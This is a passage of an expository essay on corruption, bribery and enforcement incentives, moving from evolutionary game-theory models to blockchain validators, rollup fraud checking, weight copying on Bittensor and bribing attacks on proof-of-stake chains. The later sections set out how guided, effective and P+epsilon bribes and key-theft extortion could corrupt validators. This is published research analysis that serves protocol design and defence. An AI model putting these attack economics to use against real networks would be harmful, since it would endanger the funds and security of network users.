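Experiments with people support this. *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (2017) reports that the possibility of bribery reduced the provision of a public good by 25 percent. Giving leaders more power lowered contributions, whereas it usually raises them when an institution punishes honestly. People who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more likely to accept bribes.

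### Taxpayers who punish in person

Hybrids restore cooperation under strong fines because they escape the authority's fines and still punish the people who bribe it. In a group of five hybrids with no offenders, each earns 1.3, the same as fund-payers. If Ed joins four hybrids and bribes the authority, the hybrids fine him 2.8 themselves and he ends up with −0.15.

A peer-punisher who joins four hybrids saves the 0.7 payment but owes the authority 4*B*, so hybrids can resist peer-punishers once *B* exceeds 0.175. If *B* exceeds 17.3, a lone hybrid can also spread among peer-punishers, for the same reason that a lone fund-payer can. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (2014), the published version of the study, reports that hybrids also dominate with other sizes of bribe and personal fine.

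This arrangement has a familiar weakness. An ordinary fund-payer, who pays the tax but leaves punishing in person to others, is another version of Cal. When there are no offenders, fund-payers and hybrids behave identically and earn the same 1.3, so fund-payers can replace hybrids by chance, and then bribers can move in.

Abdallah and colleagues suggest that institutions could fine these people too, as many justice systems fine citizens who pay their taxes but don't register for jury duty. They calculate that hybrids would then dominate the population permanently. Registration helps because, like a payment to the fund, it is visible before any offence occurs. But the remedy relies on a corrupt authority to collect another fine, and the model doesn't include people who might bribe that authority to avoid jury duty.

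It is also unclear how the hybrids benefit from funding the authority. In a group without offenders, they earn 0.7 less than peer-punishers, and the authority does nothing about bribery. Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explain why anyone would set up an authority that fines non-payers, since peer punishment alone sustains about as much cooperation. They suggest that a central institution might make fewer mistakes about whom to punish, a possibility the model leaves out.

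A larger omission is that the model gives the authority no income and no choices. The authority accepts every bribe, so the model can show when people gain by offering bribes but not when an official would gain by refusing one.

### Umpires who live on fees

In *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019) gave the enforcers incomes and let them choose whether to be honest or corrupt. In their game, two players meet, and each can give the other a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.5. Both first pay 0.2 to an umpire. An honest umpire fines a cheat 2, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe of 0.2 and lets the cheat go. For 0.1, a player can find out beforehand whether the umpire is honest and drop out if they don't like the answer. Players and umpires each copy the more successful members of their own group.

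When all the umpires are honest, cooperators who trust them earn 0.3 and cooperators who check earn 0.2, so people stop checking. With no bribes to take, honest and corrupt umpires both earn 0.4 a game. Corrupt umpires can then increase by chance, helped a little by the occasional cheat who looks for one. Once they are common, a cheat who meets a trusting cooperator earns 0.6 and the cooperator loses 0.7, so cooperation collapses.

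The collapse eventually makes honesty profitable again. With only corrupt umpires left, the players settle into a mix of three quarters cooperators, who check and walk away, and one quarter cheats, who don't check. A corrupt umpire gets paid only when two cheats meet, which happens in one game out of 16, so it earns 0.05 a game on average. An honest umpire would be paid in every game and earn 0.4. Honesty therefore spreads among the umpires, cooperators stop checking, and the cycle starts again.

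Nobody in this cycle has to be public-spirited. A cooperator who checks does so to avoid losing 0.7, and the umpires reform to win back customers. But this works only if players can leave and checking doesn't cost too much. With these numbers, honest umpires cannot recover if checking costs more than about 0.28.

Lee and colleagues also calculate how much of the time umpires are honest. If new strategies appear rarely, and equally often among players and umpires, the ratio of honest to corrupt umpires is 19*N* + 87 to 109, where *N* is the number of umpires. Ten umpires are honest about 72 percent of the time on average, and 100 umpires about 95 percent, because a dishonest newcomer is less likely to take over a larger group by chance. The size of the fine doesn't appear in the formula, so as long as the fine is large enough to deter cheating under an honest umpire, increasing it doesn't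 make umpires honest more often.

In larger populations where people experiment more, the cycles can fade, but a steady level of corruption remains. Lee and colleagues concede that regular cycles of corruption seem hard to find in the historical record, and they attribute this partly to delays, chance and the many layers of real government.

### Small payments to honest punishers

*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) reaches a more optimistic result. Its players also meet in pairs. Some cooperate, some cheat, some cooperate and punish cheats, and some cheat but punish other cheats. These hypocrites are the corrupt players in the model. Punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.2, and cooperators who don't punish give 0.01 to any punisher they meet. This transfer could represent money or a little extra social status.

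Although 0.01 is only a twentieth of the cost of punishing once, it gives punishers an advantage even when nobody cheats. Two cooperators earn 2 each when they meet, but if only one is a punisher, the punisher earns 2.01 and the other 1.99. Non-punishers therefore decline in a peaceful population, whereas in most of the models so far they could multiply by chance.

The payment alone doesn't remove the hypocrites, because they receive it too, so they must also face fines. Suppose every cheat is fined 5, even if he is a punisher. When two hypocrites meet, they cheat and fine each other, and each ends up with −5.2. An honest punisher who meets a hypocrite gets −1.2. If hypocrites make up nearly the whole population at first, honest punishers and ordinary cooperators can therefore both increase their share.

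In simulations that started close to this state, up to 80 percent of runs ended with honest punishers in control. This share was highest when fines were severe and punishers faced about the same fines as everyone else. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin therefore advise against punishing corrupt enforcers more harshly than others. A population that began with nearly everyone cooperating and nobody punishing ended in either cheating or hypocrisy instead.

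The result depends on people continuing to make the small payment. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin considered cooperators who keep their 0.01. When no one cheats, these cooperators earn as much as honest punishers and can replace them by chance, after which honest punishment can disappear. The second-order free-rider problem then returns, although the sum involved is much smaller.

The hypocrites in this model cheat, but they fine every other cheat they meet, including each other, so the rule is still enforced against them. An official who takes bribes, however, stops enforcing the rule against anyone who pays. A gift of 0.01 that goes to honest and corrupt punishers alike gives an official no reason to refuse a bribe of 0.35 from Ed. The official's income has to depend on refusing the bribe.

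### Penalizing only the official

Encouraging people to report bribes they have paid can make taking bribes riskier for officials. The economist Kaushik Basu proposed doing this for harassment bribes, which officials demand for services that citizens are entitled to, such as a passport. Under his proposal, only the official would face a penalty, so the citizen could complain safely.

*Bribe and Punishment* (Verma and Sengupta, 2015) tests the idea in an evolutionary model. In one example, the service is worth 1, the bribe is 0.4, complaining costs 0.1, and a complaint leads to prosecution 40 percent of the time. If the court then refunds the bribe, a complaint returns 0.16 on average, which is more than it costs. If the law penalizes the citizen as heavily as the official, a citizen who has paid is better off keeping quiet.

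Bribery disappeared at lower penalties and prosecution rates when only officials were penalized than when penalties were equal, and refunds lowered these thresholds further. But the result depended on how people learned. In another version, people reconsidered their behaviour only after doing badly, by comparing their earnings with what the alternative would have earned them. Unequal penalties then had only a marginal effect, and corrupt officials usually outnumbered honest ones. In a follow-up, *Bribery games on inter-dependent regular networks*, Verma, Nandi and Sengupta (2017) found that honest officials did better when people copied only their neighbours in a social network, although too many connections among citizens reduced this advantage.

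Ed's bribe is different because he pays for something he has no right to, and both sides profit at other people's expense. He has little reason to complain about a bribe that benefits him, and exempting him from punishment makes it safer for him to offer it. Verma and Sengupta cite an earlier study in which unequal penalties increased this kind of bribery, which is called collusive. An offender who pays a validator to ignore evidence is also engaging in collusive bribery, so a protocol that spared the payer could easily make the problem worse.

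### An enforcer with something to lose

Economists' standard answer to collusive bribes is to pay enforcers in a way that makes honesty in their interest. One method in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) is to pay higher wages and monitor the work. Another is to make enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation, so that they earn more by pursuing an offender. The reward for reporting a breach to a smart contract is a simple version of the second method.

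Under the first method, an enforcer offered a bribe *b*, with a probability *p* of being caught, does better to refuse when *p* times the loss on being caught is at least *b*. For a bribe of 0.35 and a 10 percent chance of detection, the enforcer must stand to lose at least 3.5. A well-paid job can create this loss, because a dismissed enforcer gives up the extra pay. High wages are expensive, but under Becker and Stigler's proposal the employer can recover the expense by charging an entrance fee when the enforcer takes the job. Together, the fee and the later pay work like a bond, a deposit that the enforcer gets back through honest service and loses through misconduct.

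Employers could use such bonds for ordinary workers too, but they seldom do, which is puzzling. In a simple example from *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989), a worker gains 1 by shirking and has a 5 percent chance of being caught. A bond of 20 is enough to keep him working, and the firm need not spend anything on supervision. Yet about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983.

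Part of the explanation is that a firm that can keep a worker's bond has a reason to accuse him falsely. Dickens and colleagues point out that giving forfeited bonds to charity doesn't entirely solve this, because the firm could still threaten to have the bond forfeited unless the worker accepts lower pay or worse conditions. But they doubt that this problem limits bonds at most firms. They think it more likely that firms avoid large bonds because the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and harsh punishments damage morale.

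Staking's financial terms closely follow the Becker and Stigler scheme, since validators earn pay for their service and forfeit a deposit for misconduct. The protocol can enforce the penalty without a court. Staking also protects better against false accusations than an employer's bond does, because proof of double voting requires signatures that other validators cannot forge without the accused validator's signing key.

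The scheme is weaker when an offence leaves no such proof. A validator that takes a bribe to leave a transaction out of a block hasn't signed two contradictory votes. If the protocol has no other way to detect the bribe, the probability of detection in the Becker and Stigler calculation is zero, and a larger stake doesn't deter the validator.

The other difference is who takes the bond. In the Becker and Stigler scheme, the enforcer's employer decides that misconduct has occurred and withholds the money. In the workplace version, the firm does this, and it may be too eager because it may profit from the accusation. On a blockchain, software takes the stake, but it depends on the offender's fellow validators to record the evidence. A cartel among them may be reluctant to record it, especially if its own members' stakes are at risk.

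## Why a validator may not check or report

A validator may let an offence pass even if it hasn't taken a bribe or joined a cartel. Checking a block takes computing power, reporting an offence requires paying a fee, and other validators may do the work anyway.

### When enforcing pays

Suppose a validator cares only about its own income. Enforcing a rule costs it *k*, which covers both checking and reporting, and may earn it a reward *w*. Shirking may earn it a bribe *b*, but there are two risks. With probability *π*, this validator's act decides the matter, so the offence succeeds because it shirked, and it loses *v*, perhaps through a fall in the value of its coins. With probability *p*, it suffers a penalty for shirking and loses its stake, *S*. On average, enforcing is worth *w* − *k* and shirking is worth *b* − *πv* − *pS*, so the validator enforces when

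*w* + *πv* + *pS* > *k* + *b*.

Some of the earlier results are special cases. With no reward, penalty or bribe, fund-payers and opportunists in García and Traulsen's model balance when *πv* = *k*. Becker and Stigler's condition for refusing a bribe is *pS* ≥ *b*. A fund that fines non-payers has *p* = 1.

Suppose nobody has bribed a validator. It gets no reward for enforcing, would lose 1 if the offence succeeded, has one chance in 1,000 of deciding the matter and pays 0.01 to enforce. Its stake is 32, the minimum deposit on Ethereum, in the chain's own currency. Without a penalty it shirks, because shirking saves 0.01 and adds an expected loss of only 0.001, a net gain of 0.009. With the stake at risk, it enforces if *p*, the chance of losing the stake, is above 0.009/32, or roughly one in 3,600.

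The table uses the same numbers and varies only the chance of a penalty and the bribe.

| Case | *p* | *b* | *w* + *πv* + *pS* | *k* + *b* | Enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding, shirking very hard to detect | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.01 | No |
| Free-riding, shirking a little easier to detect | 0.001 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Bribery, same chance of a penalty | 0.001 | 1 | 0.033 | 1.01 | No |
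| Bribery, much better detection | 0.05 | 1 | 1.601 | 1.01 | Yes |
| Cartel | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | No |

The value of *b* is 0 for free-riding and positive for bribery. Once enough validators have joined a cartel, they can keep the evidence against themselves off the chain, so *p* falls to zero and the size of the stake makes no difference.

A stake therefore deters free-riding cheaply as long as somebody can detect it. Designers can choose the stake, but they have much less control over *p* because it depends on other validators, who also weigh the costs and benefits of reporting free-riding.

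*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) contains a similar formula, which adds up a validator's protocol rewards, bribes and share of any stolen money, then subtracts the stake it loses to slashing. It has no term for the cost of checking or reporting. The paper also assumes that a validator passes on the certificates it holds, which are bundles of signed votes, unless withholding one earns it more. If passing them on cost even a small fee, a validator would earn more by withholding them whenever the choice didn't otherwise affect its payoff.

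### When checkers and shirkers look alike

Loi Luu and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, the verifier's dilemma, in 2015. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains how it arises among miners, who do the work of validators on Bitcoin and did so on Ethereum at the time. Miners race to produce the next block, and the winner collects a reward. A miner who first checks the previous block starts late, and smart contracts lengthen the delay because checking them means running them again. A miner who skips the check starts sooner but risks building on an invalid block.

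If every block is valid, a validator that approves everything without checking casts the same votes as one that checks everything. The chain doesn't show which of them checked, so *p* is zero, and a stake of 32 deters shirking no more than a stake of 1.

In the evolutionary models, non-punishers were just as hard to identify when there was nobody to punish, but they spread only by chance. A validator that doesn't check saves *k* on every block, so imitation favours it from the start.

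Bitcoin has had one well-documented failure of this kind. *Security Limits of Mining Before Validation in Nakamoto Consensus* (Zhou, Xiao and Qin, 2026) attributes the temporary forks of July 2015 to miners who built on an invalid block. Miners earn nothing extra for validating other people's blocks, and some start work on the next block before they have finished checking the previous one. If the previous block is invalid, all the honest work on top of it is lost.

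The miners who skipped validation in 2015 were penalized without anyone having to report them, because their blocks became worthless. But this penalty falls only on miners who encounter an invalid block, and an attacker can use it against them. Zhou and colleagues show that an attacker who averages more than one block in the time validation may take can keep drawing honest miners onto invalid branches until any chosen block drops out of the history. Bitcoin is far from this limit. It adds a block about every ten minutes, so an attacker with a third of the mining power could do this only if validation took more than half an hour.

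### Votes that rarely decide anything

On chains where validators vote, one validator's failure to check seldom changes the result. *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*, by Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, models a committee whose members can check a proposed block before voting on it. Everyone can see who voted but not who checked. Members who vote for a block that passes receive a reward, but if an invalid block passes, the self-interested members lose money because the chain's reputation suffers. Following the instructions to check every block and vote only for valid ones is not an equilibrium, because a member who expects the others to follow them does better by deviating.

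*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) adds participants who follow the rules regardless. It uses a computer science classification with three types of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, from breaking down to coordinating an attack. Altruistic ones always follow the protocol, because they can't change the software or don't want to. Rational ones follow it only when it is in their interest. In the equilibrium the paper defines, each rational participant does as well as it can, given what the altruistic and other rational participants do and assuming the Byzantine ones behave in the worst possible way.

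In their game, a block passes if it gets enough endorsements to reach a quorum. Suppose endorsing a block that passes earns 0.1, checking costs 0.01, and nearly all the other validators are altruistic. If 99 percent of blocks are valid, a validator that endorses every block without checking earns an average of 0.099 per block. One that checks first earns 0.089, and one that does nothing earns 0. The altruists stop the invalid blocks anyway, so a rational validator saves the cost of checking and loses nothing.

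Without penalties, a rational validator has a reason to check only when its vote would change the result. In a committee of nine with a quorum of five, this happens only if exactly four members are Byzantine, because all four will vote for an invalid block and one careless vote will then let it through. If the quorum is about two thirds, as in most protocols of this kind, this cannot happen. A committee of nine with a quorum of seven would need six Byzantine members, and these six could block every valid proposal.

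Reynouard and colleagues see a conflict between computer science and game theory. Computer scientists design systems so that no single participant's failure matters, but game theorists expect self-interested people to contribute to a common good only if their own contribution affects the outcome. The safer a chain is against one bad validator, the smaller *π* becomes, and the less reason each good validator has to check.

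Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues find another equilibrium, in which some members deliberately vote without checking, and this restores the others' reason to check. With one adversary in the committee of nine, three members would vote without checking and the other five would check. An invalid block then starts with four votes, so any one of the five could get it accepted by not checking. If the adversary proposes one block in nine and each checker loses a net 1 when an invalid block is accepted, a checker that skips the check loses about 0.11 per block on average and saves only 0.01.

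This division of labour works only with the right number of blind voters. Reynouard and colleagues criticize an earlier version of the scheme, arguing that the designer must know exactly how many adversaries there are. If one of the five checkers is a second adversary, the invalid block gets its fifth vote even if the other four check carefully.

### Fines and planted errors

A more obvious remedy is to fine anyone who endorses an invalid block, whether or not the block passes. The invalid block and the validator's signature on it are the proof. Reynouard and colleagues find that such fines make honest checking an equilibrium, provided that the Byzantine share of validators is at least the cost of checking divided by the fine. With a cost of 0.01 and a fine of 32, that minimum is about one in 3,200.

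The fine discourages blind endorsement only if somebody might propose an invalid block. With one rational validator among altruists, nobody proposes one, so a validator that endorses without checking is never fined. This is harmless until an attacker arrives. Validators that have stopped checking will not catch an invalid block, and the attacker may well have waited for them to stop.

Reynouard and colleagues therefore propose planting errors, an idea from a system called Truebit. Occasionally, the software privately authorizes a block's proposer to publish an invalid block. After seeing who endorses it, the proposer reveals a signature proving that the error was authorized. The proposer then gets its usual reward, and those who endorsed the block pay the fine.

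Rational validators do better by checking blocks than by endorsing them blindly if the chance that a block is a planted error exceeds the sum of the endorsement reward and the cost of checking, divided by the fine. With the numbers used here, that threshold is 0.11/32, or about one block in 290. It does not depend on how many validators are Byzantine or altruistic. The main remaining condition is that the Byzantine validators are too few to block valid proposals.

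Planted errors keep *p* in the inequality above zero when there are no real offenders, much as advance payment does for a punishment fund. They are probably the most convincing answer to the verifier's dilemma, but they leave some problems unsolved.

Validators may not check every block themselves because they can share the work. One member of a group can check each block and tell the others the result. Reynouard and colleagues warn that such groups would attract more and more members, and that one Byzantine member could then get the whole group to endorse an invalid block. Paying part of each fine to the accuser gives members a reason to betray the group. But Reynouard and colleagues point out in the conference version of the paper that a group that meets repeatedly can expel the traitor, who may lose more from expulsion than he gained from the reward.

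Validators could also all stop working. If nobody else votes, no block passes, and a validator gains nothing by checking or voting alone. Reynouard and colleagues advise against fining inactive validators, because an honest validator with a network fault looks the same as one that chose not to work.

They also consider whether validators could discipline one another without fines, by halting the chain for several blocks whenever someone endorses an invalid block. This is a form of peer punishment, but Byzantine validators could trigger it at will by pretending to be careless.

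### Rollups, where one checker is enough

In an optimistic rollup, validators have an especially strong incentive to leave checking to others. A rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts only the results there, so the main chain doesn't have to repeat the work. An optimistic rollup treats each result as correct unless someone proves it wrong within a set period. The rollup's own validators are supposed to repeat the calculations and challenge false results.

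Akaki Mamageishvili and Edward Felten note in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) that one honest validator who checks is enough to stop a fraud. If nobody checks, the proposer could use a false result to steal everything in the rollup.

*Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2025) models checking by any number of validators. Suppose a proposer earns 1 for an honest block, gains 1,000 from a fraud that nobody checks, and loses a deposit of 100 if anyone does check. Fraud and honesty then pay equally well when the chance that nobody checks is 101/1,100, or about 9 percent. If validators checked more reliably than this, no proposer would cheat, so validators would stop checking. If they checked less reliably, every proposer would cheat, and checking would pay. The chance that nobody checks therefore settles at about 9 percent.

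The chance that no validator checks a block stays at about 9 percent however many validators join, so adding validators doesn't make the rollup any safer in this respect. If all validators behave alike, a single validator checks 91 percent of blocks, each of ten checks 21 percent, and each of 100 checks about 2.4 percent. In every equilibrium, each validator leaves some blocks unchecked, and in some equilibria several validators never check.

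Liu and Zeng find that losses from fraud are lower when a few validators do all the checking and the rest do none. Fewer validators then share the reward for a successful challenge, so checking is worthwhile for them even when fraud is rarer. This division resembles García and Traulsen's mixture of fund-payers and opportunists.

Their advice to lower the proposer's deposit is harder to accept. In their calculations with many validators, losses rise as the deposit grows, but their formula for a single validator gives the opposite result. The effect seems to depend on how large the other fines are. Proposers in the model also have no reputation to lose, so it probably exaggerates how often they would cheat.

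Landis (2023) also shows, in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, that a validator with a very small deposit would rather guess and risk the penalty than pay to find out the truth. Large validators have more reason to check because, as Liu and Zeng observe in the preprint of their paper, someone who stakes through several accounts multiplies their payoffs but pays for each check only once. In the inequality, *v* and *S* grow with the validator's holdings while *k* stays the same.

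Higher rewards for challengers would help, but current rewards may be small. According to *Hollow Victory*, documents from Arbitrum, a leading optimistic rollup, guarantee the winning challenger only 1 percent of the confiscated deposit. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) argues more generally that even a diligent challenger may not recover the cost of its work.

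A rollup can test whether its validators are checking, without waiting for a fraud. Mamageishvili and Felten find that validators check all the time if such tests are frequent enough. Lee (2025) works out a detailed version in *Looking for Attention*. The proposer posts a fingerprint of the rollup's accounts, calculated from two smaller fingerprints. A smart contract occasionally picks a validator at random and requires it to submit those two smaller fingerprints. A validator that has repeated the calculations has them ready, and one that doesn't answer in time loses money. Lee concludes that testing in fewer than 1 percent of periods, with penalties under $1,000, can keep all validators attentive.

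Unlike a planted error, this test needs no false result. But it shows only that the validator has the two fingerprints, which it could have got from another validator or from the proposer. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system for checking the output of AI models that run on strangers' computers, which tries to prevent such copying. Each verifier must commit to a fingerprint of its own calculation before it learns which parts it must reveal. Verifiers also can't tell test tasks from real ones, so they can't save their effort for the tests.

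### Copied scores in Bittensor

Validators on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, have had plenty of opportunity to copy one another. The network consists of many markets, called subnets, in which "miners" supply work such as answers from an AI model and validators score its quality. These scores, called weights, determine how much each miner earns. Validators earn more when their scores agree with the consensus, in which validators with larger stakes have more influence.

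Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that validators' scores have to be public so that everyone can see that the payments are fair. But a validator can then read the others' scores and submit similar ones without evaluating any miners. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organization behind the network, reports that some validators were doing this and earning at least as much as honest ones.

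A copier can earn more than an honest validator because the system gives no credit for the part of a score that exceeds the consensus. Suppose the consensus gives two miners 0.5 each, and an honest validator scores them 0.6 and 0.4. The validator gets credit for 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.9 in total. A copier that submits 0.5 and 0.5 gets credit for the full 1. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers used to calculate the likely consensus, copy it, and earn higher returns than any single honest validator.

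Some validators had more sympathetic motives for copying. Taostats' *Weight Copying* says that miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake, so a new validator may be unable to evaluate them. If it copies other validators' weights, it can show good returns and attract investors who add to its stake. Some subnets responded by cutting off copiers' access to their data.

Copiers are hard to identify. Opentensor gives an example of two validators whose scores each look like a delayed copy of the other's. An honest validator with a slow connection can also look like a copier. Opentensor therefore proposed making copying unprofitable by having validators submit their scores in sealed form and reveal them later, so that a copier would have only old scores to copy.

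Opentensor tested the effect of hiding scores on historical data from 30 subnets by adding an imaginary copier with 5 percent of the stake in each. Hiding the scores reduced the copier's return on its stake below that of the median validator in 20 subnets. In five of these, a delay of just over an hour was enough, while others needed nearly a day. In the other ten subnets, the copier earned a higher return than the median validator at every delay tested.

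Even in the 20 successes, the copier always earned at least 82 percent of the median return. Below that level, it would do better to hand its stake to an honest validator and pay that validator's 18 percent commission. Opentensor therefore expected some copying to continue. The comparison also leaves out what the copier saves by not evaluating anyone, so a copier earning slightly less than the median may still come out ahead. Longer delays also hurt good new miners, who wait longer for recognition.

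Opentensor mentions random tests as another possibility. If a test with a known answer appears with probability *p*, a penalty proportional to 1/*p* keeps the expected loss from failing it the same however rare the tests are. When no right answer exists, as with a generated image, the network could use peer prediction, which pays validators based on how well their reports predict one another's. *It Takes Two* (2024) warns that standard versions become unreliable when cheating is extremely rare, because nobody can estimate its probability well. That is a serious problem for checking blocks, which are nearly always valid, but probably a smaller one for scoring miners, whose quality varies.

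*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) found that validators' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (about 0.80 to 0.95 across subnets) than with their performance (about 0.50). The paper suggests discouraging copying by tying more of the reward to performance. However, it measures performance by agreement with the consensus, which is what copiers do best, so this change could make copying more profitable unless the scores are hidden.

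Bittensor adopted concealment, and Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the launch of one version to December 2024. The network's guide, updated in August 2026, says the feature makes copying impossible unless the miners' rankings hardly change. In that case old scores remain accurate, and "nothing can prevent weight copying." Bittensor advises subnet owners to design tasks that require miners to keep improving, so that old scores go out of date. On a subnet where the best miners stay the best, a copier can submit accurate scores without evaluating anyone, and this matters only when a miner gets worse or a better one arrives.

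## Paying validators not to enforce

A validator that accepts a bribe keeps all of the money but suffers only a small part of the harm. Suppose 1,000 validators have each staked 32, and an attack would halve the value of the currency they staked. Each would lose 16, measured at the old price. But a single validator's choice probably won't change whether the attack succeeds. If it has one chance in 1,000 of deciding the outcome, accepting adds an expected loss of only 0.016, so a bribe of 0.02 is enough. A briber who pays 334 validators this much spends less than 7, and if the attack succeeds, the validators together lose 16,000. In the payoff inequality, *b* exceeds *πv*, so without a penalty the validator gains by accepting.

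*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) argues that validators' large holdings of a chain's currency give it very little protection from attack, contrary to a common assumption. If the price falls, honest and bribed validators both lose money, but only the bribed ones receive anything in return. The paper calculates that without slashing, a briber could corrupt a third of the validators at a cost close to zero.

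A very large staker is harder to bribe, because an organization with a quarter of the stake would bear a quarter of the validators' losses, and its votes would often decide whether the attack succeeded.

### Paying for obedience or for success

The terms of a bribe matter as well as its size. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares two kinds of bribe. In guided bribing, the briber pays every validator that follows instructions, whether or not the attack succeeds. In effective bribing, the briber pays only if it succeeds. Both require validators to sign two conflicting blocks. The attack succeeds if validators with at least a third of the voting power do so, and the price of the currency then falls. The briber pays in dollars, so the fall doesn't reduce the bribe's value.

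Under guided bribing without penalties, honesty is not an equilibrium. If everyone else is honest, a small validator can take the bribe without losing the value of its coins, because the attack still fails. Everyone accepting the bribe is an equilibrium, since a validator that refuses alone can't stop the attack and only gives up the bribe.

There are also equilibria in between. Suppose ten validators each have a tenth of the voting power. Three of them can take the bribe safely, since 30 percent is too little for the attack to succeed. A fourth would raise the total to 40 percent, which is enough for the attack to succeed and bring down the price, so it refuses if its bribe is smaller than the loss it would suffer. The briber has then paid three validators, but the attack fails. This outcome is much less plausible with a million validators, because they would have to know almost exactly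 how many others had accepted.

Under effective bribing, it is an equilibrium for all validators to stay honest, and also for all of them to accept the bribe. A validator that accepts alone gets nothing, because the attack fails. If it expects everyone else to accept, it does better by joining them. Karakostas and colleagues found no equilibrium of this kind in which only some validators accept. A chain whose validators trust one another to be honest can therefore resist effective bribes without penalties, but a briber could still succeed by convincing enough of them that the others will accept.

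### A bribe that costs nothing

A third kind of bribe works regardless of what validators expect. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The bribe applies to a system in which people vote on whether a statement is true, and each person who votes with the majority receives a reward of, say, 1. The system has no other way of finding the answer, so it relies on each voter being truthful because they expect the others to be.

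A briber who wants the false answer to win promises to pay 1.1 to everyone who votes for it if the truthful answer wins, and nothing if the false answer wins.

| Your vote | Most others vote truthfully | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 0 |
| False, without the bribe | 0 | 1 |
| False, with the promised bribe | 1.1 | 1 |

With the bribe on offer, a false vote pays more whichever side wins. Self-interested voters therefore all vote falsely, the false side wins, and the briber owes them nothing. The briber must still convince them that it can pay, for example by locking the money in a smart contract. With 1,000 voters, it would need to set aside about 550 and would get all of it back.

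Forks have the same structure, because miners or validators earn little or nothing for supporting the branch that loses. Buterin's example is Bitcoin, where miners then earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the winning branch. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who mined on the attacker's branch, payable only if that branch lost. Everyone would then mine on it, and it would win.

The next table compares the three kinds of bribe when there is no slashing.

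| When the briber pays | Gain from accepting if all others are honest | Gain from accepting if all others accept | Cost to the briber if the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the validator obeys | The bribe | The bribe | All the bribes |
| Only if the attack works | Nothing | The bribe | All the bribes |
| Only if the attack fails | The bribe minus the usual reward | The usual reward | Nothing |

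Voters could try to exploit the offer. If just over half voted truthfully and the rest voted falsely, the truthful side would win and the others could collect the bribe, leaving the group as a whole much better off. But Buterin points out that if the bribe is large enough, each voter would gain by switching to the bribed side, and the plan would fail. This is similar to Cal's problem, since somebody has to give up the better payoff for the group's sake.

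Large deposits are a more practical defence. If voters in the minority lose a deposit when the vote is close, the briber has to promise more than the deposit and the reward combined. A successful attack still costs the briber nothing, but the briber must show that it has an enormous amount of money. Buterin thinks designers might reasonably assume that no attacker can do this.

### What slashing changes

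Slashing, unlike a fall in price, hurts only the validators that took the bribe. If the attack requires them to sign conflicting blocks, they can lose their stakes even when it succeeds. Deb and colleagues conclude that the briber must then pay each validator at least its stake, so corrupting a third of the validators costs a third of everything staked. Karakostas and colleagues put a third of Ethereum's deposits at $21.5 billion in January 2024. Slashing also removes the advantage of a bribe payable only if the attack fails, because the validators now need compensation when it succeeds too. However, this all assumes that the surviving chain carries out the slashing, which the bribed validators have a strong incentive to prevent.

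Karakostas and colleagues are less optimistic about slashing. They find that honesty is an equilibrium under guided bribing as long as no validator's bribe is worth more than its deposit. But the deposit is in the chain's own currency, which loses value if the attack succeeds. Suppose a deposit is worth 32 and a successful attack would cut the currency's price by three quarters. A validator that expects the attack to fail won't accept a bribe below 32, but one that expects it to succeed will accept anything above 8, because its deposit would then be worth only 8. For bribes between 8 and 32, universal honesty and universal corruption are both equilibria.

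A more destructive attack is therefore cheaper to sustain. Ethereum's deposits were worth $64.6 billion at the beginning of 2024. If an attack reduced the currency's price by 90 percent, bribes totalling about $6.5 billion would keep every validator corrupt. Deb and colleagues miss this effect because they assume that the currency becomes worthless when they calculate without slashing, but keeps its full value when they calculate with it. Still, the briber would have trouble getting validators to this equilibrium, because a small bribe is attractive to a validator only if it believes the others will accept.

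Ethereum's penalties also make the first few bribes cheap. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes rules under which a validator that double-signs alone loses about 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) of its 32. A further penalty grows with the number of validators slashed within about 36 days. If offenders hold 10 percent of the stake, each loses about 10.6 ETH, and if they hold a third, each loses all 32. A briber can therefore recruit a few validators for little more than 1 ETH each but must offer each one far more to recruit a third of them.

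A heavy penalty can also be used as a threat. Someone who steals a validator's signing key can demand a ransom by threatening to commit an offence in the validator's name. Bhudia and colleagues show that paying can be in the owner's interest, provided that payment guarantees the validator a safe exit. An employer who could have a worker's bond forfeited could threaten the worker in a similar way.

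Some chains use dilution instead of slashing or along with it. An offender keeps its coins but receives none of the newly issued ones, so its share of the total shrinks. Karakostas and colleagues analyse dilution the same way as slashing, with the withheld coins in place of the deposit. Dilution doesn't require validators to lock up money, but issuing new coins lowers the value of ordinary users' holdings.

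### The price of one Ethereum block

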